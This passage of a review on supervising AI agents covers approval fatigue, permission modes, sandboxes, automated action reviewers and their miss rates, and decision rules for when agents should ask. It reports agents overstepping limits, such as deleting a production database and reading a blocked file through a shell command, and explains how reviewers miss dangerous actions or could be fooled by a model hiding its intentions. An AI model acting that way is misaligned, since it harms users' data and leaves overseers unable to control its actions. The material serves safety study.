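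In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including destructive commands and access to secret files. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

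Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking the code afterwards can't make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no sign of it in the code.

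Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warning developers about the dangers may not be enough to change their habits, though it doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

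Both surveys rely on people's own accounts, and "close review" can mean different things to different people. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

These habits matter for tools that learn a user's preferences from past decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of a settled choice. A tool that treats a tired user's clicks as preferences could keep allowing actions the user approved only because they weren't paying attention.

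### Interrupting instead of approving

More experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one at a time but interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

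Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, supervisors don't need to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The same figures could arise even if supervision had not improved. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt. When they switch to automatic approval, some of those refusals will become interruptions, even if they pay no more attention than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February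 had averaged about five a day.

People also interrupt agents for many reasons that have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to correct the agent or provide missing technical context (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. A higher interruption rate may therefore mean that users are steering the work more, without stopping more harmful actions.

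Interrupting also comes later than approval, because the agent has already begun to act. It works if someone is watching and can either stop the agent before it does damage or undo the damage afterwards. A part-time supervisor who is in a meeting isn't watching, and some actions finish in seconds.

In real coding sessions, users make many of their corrections after the agent has finished a turn. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A model labelled these responses, and the volunteers who published their logs may not be typical. Pushing back after a turn is often soon enough for code, since a developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it, but it is too late if the agent has already sent a confidential email.

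Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy used more safeguards, as might be expected if experienced users were replacing approval with stronger supervision elsewhere. These developers also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. The survey didn't test whether they watched the agent more closely, so it doesn't rule out Anthropic's interpretation. But none of these studies measured the share of harmful actions that users stopped in time, so the evidence shows that oversight happens later but not whether it is better.

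### Approval in reports of damaged files

Oversight that begins after an agent has acted can come too late to prevent permanent loss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, including confirmed incidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing could be determined, but 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved at least some permanent loss.

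Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. These include the 80 cases of automatic approval and the 31 uninformative prompts mentioned earlier, with some reports in both groups. In most of the 105, therefore, nobody reviewed the action. The researchers attributed the other 185 reports only to the model or the software that runs it. In some of these, an agent that could not read a file with one tool read it with a shell command instead.

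The reports can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions caused no harm. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, and Anthropic found that a similar share of interactive Claude Code sessions, 25%, start in bypass mode. The two figures cover different products and periods, so their similarity doesn't show that automatic approval is safe. Public reports also overrepresent dramatic losses, because a user who refuses a bad command and loses nothing has little reason to post about it.

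Uninformative prompts can also push people towards automatic approval. In one example from the study, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a shell script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The prompt didn't show the one-word change the script would make. It did include an option to stop being asked about that editing command, so a user who wanted to avoid deciphering another script could click once to let the agent make later edits without asking.

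## How current agents ask, allow and block

Permission prompts are one of the controls on what an agent can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 15 asked users for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit which files, tools or networks it could use, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. The survey found no product that automatically checked each action against the user's request.

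In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions. In this mode, a model reviews the agent's actions. Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default, but offers an automated reviewer called Auto-review.

### Prompts, rules and sandboxes

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. In "accept edits" mode, it can edit files in the working folder without asking. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it can also run common file commands there without asking, including those that move and delete files. An office manager who chose this mode to avoid prompts about renamed files might therefore get no prompt when the agent deletes a folder of old contracts.

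In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes before making any. The user can then approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or ask for a revised plan. The user therefore accepts the plan and chooses how closely to supervise the rest of the work with a single click.

Users can also write rules that allow an action, deny it or make the agent ask first. Anthropic says that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a broader deny rule. Rules are predictable, but they match the text of a command, so they can miss the same command written another way.

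An instruction in the conversation is less dependable than a deny rule. If the manager writes "never delete anything under contracts", auto mode treats this as a reason to block deletions there. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the instruction can be lost. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. Using one matters most on tasks that last for hours.

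Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that most products let people widen an agent's permissions during a session but gave little help in narrowing them again. No product showed users the combined permissions they had granted by clicking "always allow" during a session.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a command can reach once it runs. OpenAI separates this from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. By default, Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the current workspace, but it asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. This avoids many prompts. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

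A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the manager makes the shared drive the agent's workspace, the agent can delete the contracts without leaving the sandbox. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

Bypass modes remove most of these checks. Codex's full access mode removes file and network limits and approval prompts. Claude Code's bypass mode still applies deny rules, and by default it stops commands that it recognises as deleting critical locations, such as the user's home folder. In the terminal, it shows an approval prompt for these deletions. If nobody responds within two minutes, it blocks them and lets the agent continue with other work.

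The table compares five products on the survey's six dimensions. The Claude Code and Codex columns are current as of late 2026, and the others as of April.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Devin | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | Edits, commands, network use, plans | Actions outside the sandbox | Shell commands | Plans and finished code changes | Terminal commands |
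| Granularity | One action or a whole plan | One action | One command | One checkpoint | One command |
| Trigger | Most changes in manual mode; ask rules or repeated blocks in auto mode | Crossing the sandbox boundary | Estimated risk | A plan or code change is ready | Every terminal command |
| Response options | Allow, stop asking, refuse, switch to auto mode | Allow, stop asking, refuse | Administrators can set allow, warn, extra check or deny | Approve or send back with comments | Allow, always allow, refuse |
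| Fatigue mitigation | Rules, sandbox, auto mode | Rules, sandbox, Auto-review | Auto-run mode | Approval of plans instead of steps | "Always allow" |
| Information shown | Command text; before-and-after view of edits | Command text | Summary with expandable detail | Plan, then line-by-line changes | Very little |

Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays, such as plans and before-and-after views, appear with less common kinds of request. The command prompts that people see most often usually show a single line of raw text.

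### Auto mode step by step

Suppose the office manager's agent runs in auto mode with the shared drive as its working folder, and issues a command to delete "contracts_old".

Claude Code first checks the manager's rules. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule produces a prompt, and a narrow allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit almost any program, such as a rule for all Python commands.

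If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those in the working folder without further review. Anthropic notes that programmers can check such edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies of their files. A shared drive may not keep earlier copies, so this step protects the manager less than it protects a programmer.

Most other actions, including this deletion, go to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. In the first version, a quick check screened each action and leaned towards blocking. A slower check then reconsidered the flagged actions, writing out its reasoning. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its searches. Anthropic left these out so that the agent's arguments and text planted in files couldn't influence the decision.

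The classifier therefore has no file listing to show that 60 of the contracts exist nowhere else. It has to work out what the manager authorised. By default, it should block the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session, unless the user has specifically asked for it. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which can overwrite shared code history, but "force-push this branch" does. By the same standard, a request to remove duplicates shouldn't authorise deleting the whole folder.

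After a block, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to do the task. It might move the folder to an archive or ask the manager. The manager gets a notification and can approve the blocked action so that the agent can retry it. Meanwhile the agent can keep sorting other folders, whereas a manual prompt would have held up the task until the meeting ended.

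Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, and manual prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If nobody is available to answer the prompt during an unattended run, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on.

A user can lift many blocks by clearly asking for the action, but not a *hard denial*. The built-in hard denial covers sending code, secrets or other sensitive data to places the classifier treats as untrusted, and organisations can add their own. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This extra effort could help a distracted supervisor, because a quick "yes, go on" doesn't override the block.

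On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's published safety data on auto mode cover only Claude Code, and the results may not carry over to office work, where mistakes are often harder to undo.

### How well automated reviewers perform

Anthropic tested the first version of the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% from sampling error alone.

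The quick check on its own missed only 6.6% of those cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The slower check therefore removed most of the false blocks but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but counted weak evidence of consent as enough. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force push.

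When auto mode wrongly blocks a call, the agent usually just tries again, which takes none of the supervisor's time. The number of blocks is weak evidence of how many were justified. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But that figure could arise without any dangerous actions. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, independently of one another, a session with 26 such calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

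In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval, but these figures are harder to interpret than they look. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, as with deleting rows from a production database.

Anthropic's safety system picked out the flagged sessions as worth reviewing, so they are not a random sample. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurs in 24 sessions in each. If the system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. The two modes would be equally safe, and the whole gap would come from how many harmless sessions the system flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions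 it flagged in each mode.

People may also choose manual approval for more dangerous work. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode when working on production systems, where the most severe harm is most likely. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review them well. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction if auto-mode sessions involve more work, since each one would give the agent more chances to make a serious mistake.

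Tests on planted attacks aren't affected by who chose which mode, but they are weaker evidence about everyday use. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

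Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the gains will extend to new attacks. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary work, where most dangerous actions are mistakes or overeager attempts to help.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which outside content was designed to redirect the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when Anthropic's latest models ran without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost no room to lower the rate. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's Auto-review. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before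 Anthropic published these results.

Anthropic arranged both of these outside tests. Independent evidence is more limited. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites one stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

### Codex's Auto-review

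Codex's sandbox keeps most actions away from the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode, but Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

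The user therefore had three interruptions instead of 720. OpenAI stresses that these proportions depend on the task and the sandbox. A badly chosen sandbox boundary could reduce interruptions just as much by leaving dangerous actions inside it, where Auto-review doesn't check them.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in real work. Some users may have approved requests that they should have refused, so the other 0.9% may include correct blocks as well as false ones. In synthetic tests of overeager behavior, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the bad actions. Anthropic's first classifier caught 83% of a small set of real cases, but the two companies used different tests, so these figures don't show which system is better.

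Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. It isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Rules written by users

Users could also set their own limits before the agent starts. In August 2026, Yan tested this idea on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

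One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
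|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with an automated reviewer. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but the study couldn't show that they saved time overall. They might save time over weeks of use, since people would write them only once.

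The rules were weak mainly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The assistant completed 148 actions that went too far, and people had approved 133 of them when prompted. For private information, "never" would have stopped every unnecessary action without blocking a necessary one, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. The other 25 couldn't have known this in advance, so it was reasonable not to rule those actions out.

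People who had chosen "ask" approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Selection could explain some of this difference, because anyone determined to refuse could have chosen "never" and avoided the prompt. But it can't easily explain why people who wrote rules also approved more of these actions per person (3.8 compared with 2.8) despite getting fewer prompts. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study didn't test this.

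Approving overreach was not always a mistake. In every group, at least 84% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. They also risked no money or data of their own. Yan added 19 people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

Narrower rules might be better. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one recipient, the system could offer a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about everyone else. Before the user chooses an "ask" rule, the system could also show how many prompts it is likely to produce.

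### What filtering leaves for the supervisor

Supporters of automated review argue that people have limited attention and shouldn't use it on hundreds of harmless commands. They can point to the experiment in which Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Critics worry that the requests that still reach people will be rarer or harder to judge, and that people who seldom make decisions will get worse at making them.

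Whether the person sees a smaller share of bad requests depends on which requests reach them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them bad, and an automated reviewer performs as Anthropic's first classifier did. The reviewer would block about 25 bad requests and four harmless ones.

- If the person checks the 29 blocked requests, about 86% are bad.
- If the person checks the 971 that the reviewer allowed, only five, or about 0.5%, are bad.

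In the second arrangement, the low-prevalence effect would make the person more likely to miss bad requests. The first arrangement avoids this but leaves nobody to catch the five bad requests that the reviewer allowed. It also loses much of its advantage when bad requests are very rare. If one request in 1,000 were bad, only about one in six blocked requests would be bad.

In Yan's small experiment, filtering out harmless requests didn't by itself help people judge the rest. The automated reviewer raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%, but people blocked 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% among those asked about everything. That difference is well within the study's margin of error. The session lasted only minutes, so people had little time to tire of prompts, and filtering might help more after hours of work.

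The remaining requests may well be subtler. Anthropic's classifier mostly failed on actions that looked authorised, and a skimming supervisor could easily make the same mistake. But these cases depend on what the user meant, which the user knows better than any model. Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models won't remove this problem, because some of the necessary information was never in the prompt. For example, no reviewer could know that the legal department still needs the old contracts if nobody has mentioned it.

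There is less evidence on whether users lose practice. A Codex user who answers three requests instead of 720 gets very little practice judging them, and may also know less about what the agent has been doing. This is a reasonable concern because, in the earlier navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people who had watched an automated system were slower to take over when it failed. But someone who approved 720 requests without reading them wouldn't get much useful practice either.

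Some users decide for themselves which decisions reach them instead of relying on the reviewer. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro who personally checks code reviews before the agent sends them. These users keep decisions that affect their colleagues, even if a classifier would rate the action safe. Most of these requests will be harmless, so the users still have to stay attentive, but they see such requests regularly and know the people involved.

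An agent should still ask questions when its instructions are unclear, even if its permission prompts are filtered. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, unless the user's instructions call for it. So an agent may never ask whether the old contracts count as duplicates, and the classifier will then have to decide whether to allow a deletion that one early question could have prevented.

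## When an agent should ask

Asking about the old contracts would interrupt the office manager's meeting, and the agent may well be right without asking. Whether it should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how likely the manager is to catch the mistake.

### The basic rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model the choice by comparing the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from asking. Let p be the probability that the agent's intended action is right, w the loss from a wrong action, and c the loss from asking, which is mostly the person's time. A correct action causes no loss.

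- If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is (1 − p)w.
- If the agent asks, the cost is c, because the rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer.

An agent should ask when p, its probability of being right, is below 1 − c/w, where c is the harm to the manager from an interruption and w is the harm from a wrong decision. Below that threshold, the expected harm from acting without asking, (1 − p)w, is greater than c. The threshold is 95% if a wrong deletion would be 20 times as bad as an interruption, and 75% if a badly named folder would be four times as bad. An agent that is 90% sure of both decisions should therefore ask about the deletion but name the folder without asking.

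The agent has to estimate p, though. If its estimate is too high by a constant μ, it asks when p + μ is below 1 − c/w, so its real threshold for p is 1 − c/w − μ. With w = 20c, an overestimate of ten percentage points lowers the threshold from 95% to 85%. An agent with an 86% chance of being right would then go ahead without asking, and its expected loss would be 2.8c instead of c. An agent that underestimates p by four points has a threshold of 99%. At p = 98%, it would ask, losing c to avoid an expected loss of 0.4c.

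DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. But in a single decision, underconfidence can waste at most c, on a needless question, while overconfidence can lose w. The language models they tested overestimated their own accuracy more often than they underestimated it.

### A supervisor who misses errors

This kind of work commonly assumes that people always answer correctly, which matters a great deal when the supervisor is part-time. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which also sets thresholds for sending cases to human reviewers, makes the same assumption and leaves imperfect reviewers to future work.

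Adding the detection rate, d, gives a more realistic rule. This is an extension of the published rule and not a result from the paper. If the supervisor catches a share d of bad requests, asking costs c + (1 − p)(1 − d)w, which is the interruption plus the errors that the supervisor lets through. That is less than the cost of acting alone only when

(1 − p) · d · w > c

so the threshold becomes 1 − c/(d · w). The table shows the effect when w = 20c. For comparison, an agent that is 90% sure and acts without asking has an expected cost of 2c.

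| Detection rate | Ask when p is below | Expected cost of asking when p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 1.0c |
| 50% | 90% | 2.0c |
| 13.6% | 63% | 2.7c |
| 5% | 0% | 2.9c |

The last two detection rates are those of Anthropic's testers, overall and after 50 or more prompts. At a 5% detection rate, asking never has a net benefit. Even if every request were bad, the supervisor would prevent only one error in 20, for an average benefit of c per request, which equals the burden of each interruption.

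An agent with an inattentive supervisor still shouldn't delete a folder when it is only 65% sure. At that level, acting alone has an expected loss of 7c, and asking a supervisor who catches 13.6% of errors has a slightly higher one, so both are bad choices. The agent could instead leave the folder alone and mention it in the summary, which might take the manager a minute or two. A low detection rate is therefore a reason to choose a safer action, use an automated reviewer or write a clearer request.

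The extension leaves out that supervisors sometimes refuse good actions, which makes asking less worthwhile, and that they know things the agent doesn't, which makes it more worthwhile. For example, if a manager blocks a command because the legal department still needs the contracts, and says so, the agent can use that information for the rest of the task.

For this reason, the extended rule suits permission prompts better than open questions. Someone who would miss a dangerous shell command may easily say whether old contracts count as duplicates. The formula should use the detection rate for the kind of request the agent is about to make, which few developers will have measured.

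### How one request affects the next

The term c covers only the interruption itself. If each request also leaves the supervisor a little less attentive, more errors will get through later. With S as the expected loss from those extra errors, the agent should ask only when (1 − p) · d · w is greater than c + S.

For example, suppose 20 more requests will follow this one, each has a 10% chance of being bad, and a missed error causes a loss of 20c. If this request lowers the detection rate for each later request by two percentage points, then S = 20 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 20c = 0.8c. With a detection rate of 50%, the threshold for asking falls from 90% to 82%.

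*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses the same two-point decline in a simulation. A language model scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk, and the system sent those above a cut-off to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity, after which its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the system sent every action.

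These percentages are high because Turan deliberately chose hard cases. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that a middle rate works best follows from the assumed decline in attention, so it is not evidence about how quickly real people tire. But it shows that a developer can't assume more requests mean more safety.

An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When the system sent 26%, the attack didn't start to work until after about 100 routine actions.

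The best threshold for asking changes if the supervisor's attention changes during a session. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system that decides whether an AI model or a person should classify each image, based partly on how many images the person has already handled. The simulated experts improved as they warmed up, then got worse. The system was more accurate than methods that ignored workload when both gave the experts the same share of the images. Because the researchers wrote the fatigue curve that the experts followed, the result is better evidence for the method than for any particular limit on requests.

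Even a well-rested manager who returns from two meetings to 30 requests has good reason to skim them. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a backlog of AI drafts, where time spent on one draft delays the others. As the queue gets busier, the reviewer's best response is to review each draft less thoroughly and leave more drafts unreviewed.

Some questions have the opposite effect because they make later ones unnecessary. If the agent asks at the start whether old contracts count as duplicates, it may avoid a dozen requests about individual folders. For a question like this, S is negative, and the agent should ask even when it is fairly confident.

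### Checkpoints in a long task

An agent on a long task also has to decide how much work to do between checks. An early mistake can spoil all the later work if the supervisor checks only at the end, but checking every step may take them as much effort as doing the job themselves.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most dealt with errors in the same way:

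1. *Confirm.* The person looks at the latest result and judges whether it is right.
2. *Diagnose.* If it is wrong, they go through the steps in order until they find the first error.
3. *Correct.* They tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. *Redo.* The agent repeats that step and everything after it.

The researchers used this cycle to develop a method for choosing the checkpoints that minimise total time. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish has three parts. The person always spends time confirming step j. If everything is right, the task continues from j. If something is wrong, the person finds and corrects the first error, the agent redoes the work, and the task continues from the last correct step.

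In symbols, with V(i) as the shortest expected time to finish from confirmed step i:

T(i, j) = t + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ Q(m) · [D(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

V(i) = the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checkpoints j

Here t is the time to confirm, and P(i, j) is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct. The sum covers each step m where the first error could be, and Q(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m. D(m) is the time to find and correct that error, and R(m) is the time to redo steps m to j. The last step always has a check, so the algorithm starts there and works backwards.

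Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5. The first two steps are the least reliable, with only a 49% chance that both are right, so it is worth checking them before building on them. There is a 65% chance that the other three are all right, and stopping between them would take more time than it saved.

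Solving the recursion gives an expected time of about 7.5 units for this schedule, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These totals exclude the agent's first attempt and the time to explain corrections, which the researchers assume are the same under every schedule. The schedule also adapts to what the person finds, so if step 2 is wrong, the next check comes after step 3.

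Forty-eight people then tested the method on simulated shopping, image editing and cooking-game tasks of eight to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

Scheduled checks helped most when the error came early, cutting the time by about 29%. They saved 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because people had fewer steps to consider.

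The results are harder to apply to a manager in a meeting. Participants in the experiment spent an average of 78% of the time waiting while the agent worked. The manager doesn't mind if the agent spends an extra minute redoing a step, but does mind leaving a conversation to check its work. The model includes the time to confirm a result but has no separate penalty for an interruption. Adding one would lead to fewer checks.

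The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they reach a checkpoint. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. Missing an error at a checkpoint can do extra harm, because the model then treats all the earlier steps as correct and searches only the later ones. Participants in the main experiment had good reason to stay alert, since six of their seven trials contained an error. People who rarely encounter errors would probably miss more of them.

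The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the method put a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of success or less. At 99%, it left only the check at the end. Checking only at the end may be reasonable if the agent is editing a photograph and can start again, but not if an earlier step deletes the original.

### Actions that can't be undone

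When an agent can't reverse an action, w may be so large that the agent should ask even a poor supervisor unless it is very sure it's right. Suppose losing the 60 contracts would be 1,000 times as bad as an interruption. With a perfect supervisor, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure. With a supervisor who catches only 5% of errors, the threshold is still 98%. When a mistake would be only moderately bad, a poor supervisor can make asking pointless.

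Asking may give little protection. If the agent is 97% sure, deleting the folder without asking has an expected loss of 30c, where c is the loss from one interruption. Asking a supervisor who catches only 5% of errors lowers this to 29.5c. Moving the folder to an archive for a month would be much better. A mistake might then be only twice as bad as an interruption, so the agent wouldn't need to ask this supervisor at all.

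When an agent weighs the harm a mistake could do, it should include the effect on later work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit later corrections. If the agent deletes the contracts and then sorts the rest of the drive by client, the manager may end up with incomplete files and an index that doesn't show anything is missing.

An agent's estimate of p, its chance of being right, is least useful for high-stakes actions. The agent would have to distinguish 99.9% from 99%, and a small bias in its estimate could make it skip a question it should have asked. It is safer to require a human check for certain actions, however confident the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest this for high-stakes actions because their model counts only time.

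Developers can often draw up the list in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether software can reverse their effects on the outside world, and argues that the mix of reversible and irreversible actions in a task depends on the agent's tools. On the shared drive, renaming a file is easy to reverse, but deleting one without a backup is not. The list should stay short, because mandatory checks on every small deletion would use up the attention supervisors need for large ones.

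### Asking early or late

An early question can prevent wasted work, but the agent may not yet know what to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing by removing a piece of information from 84 tasks and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. In other runs, the agent had full instructions from the start or never received the missing information.

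The results were clearest on a set of short tasks that required agents to use several software tools. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent got the missing information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
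| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that is missing a goal doesn't know what to produce, and one that is missing an input doesn't know which data to use. Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work depends on the missing piece. If a fraction C of the actions so far depend on it, the answer is worth at most 1 − C times its value at the start. Almost everything depends on the goal, whereas an agent can sometimes find the right data by exploring.

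The paper's results don't support its general conclusion that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, and that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. On a set of programming tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. On a set of simulated office tasks, timing made little difference because the agents usually failed anyway. The table's figures for missing goals also come from only 18 combinations of task and model.

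The more cautious conclusion is that agents should settle the goal before they start, because an early answer is rarely less useful than a late one, though a late one may still help. The experiment also supplied every answer without any penalty for asking, so it doesn't show when an answer is worth interrupting someone.

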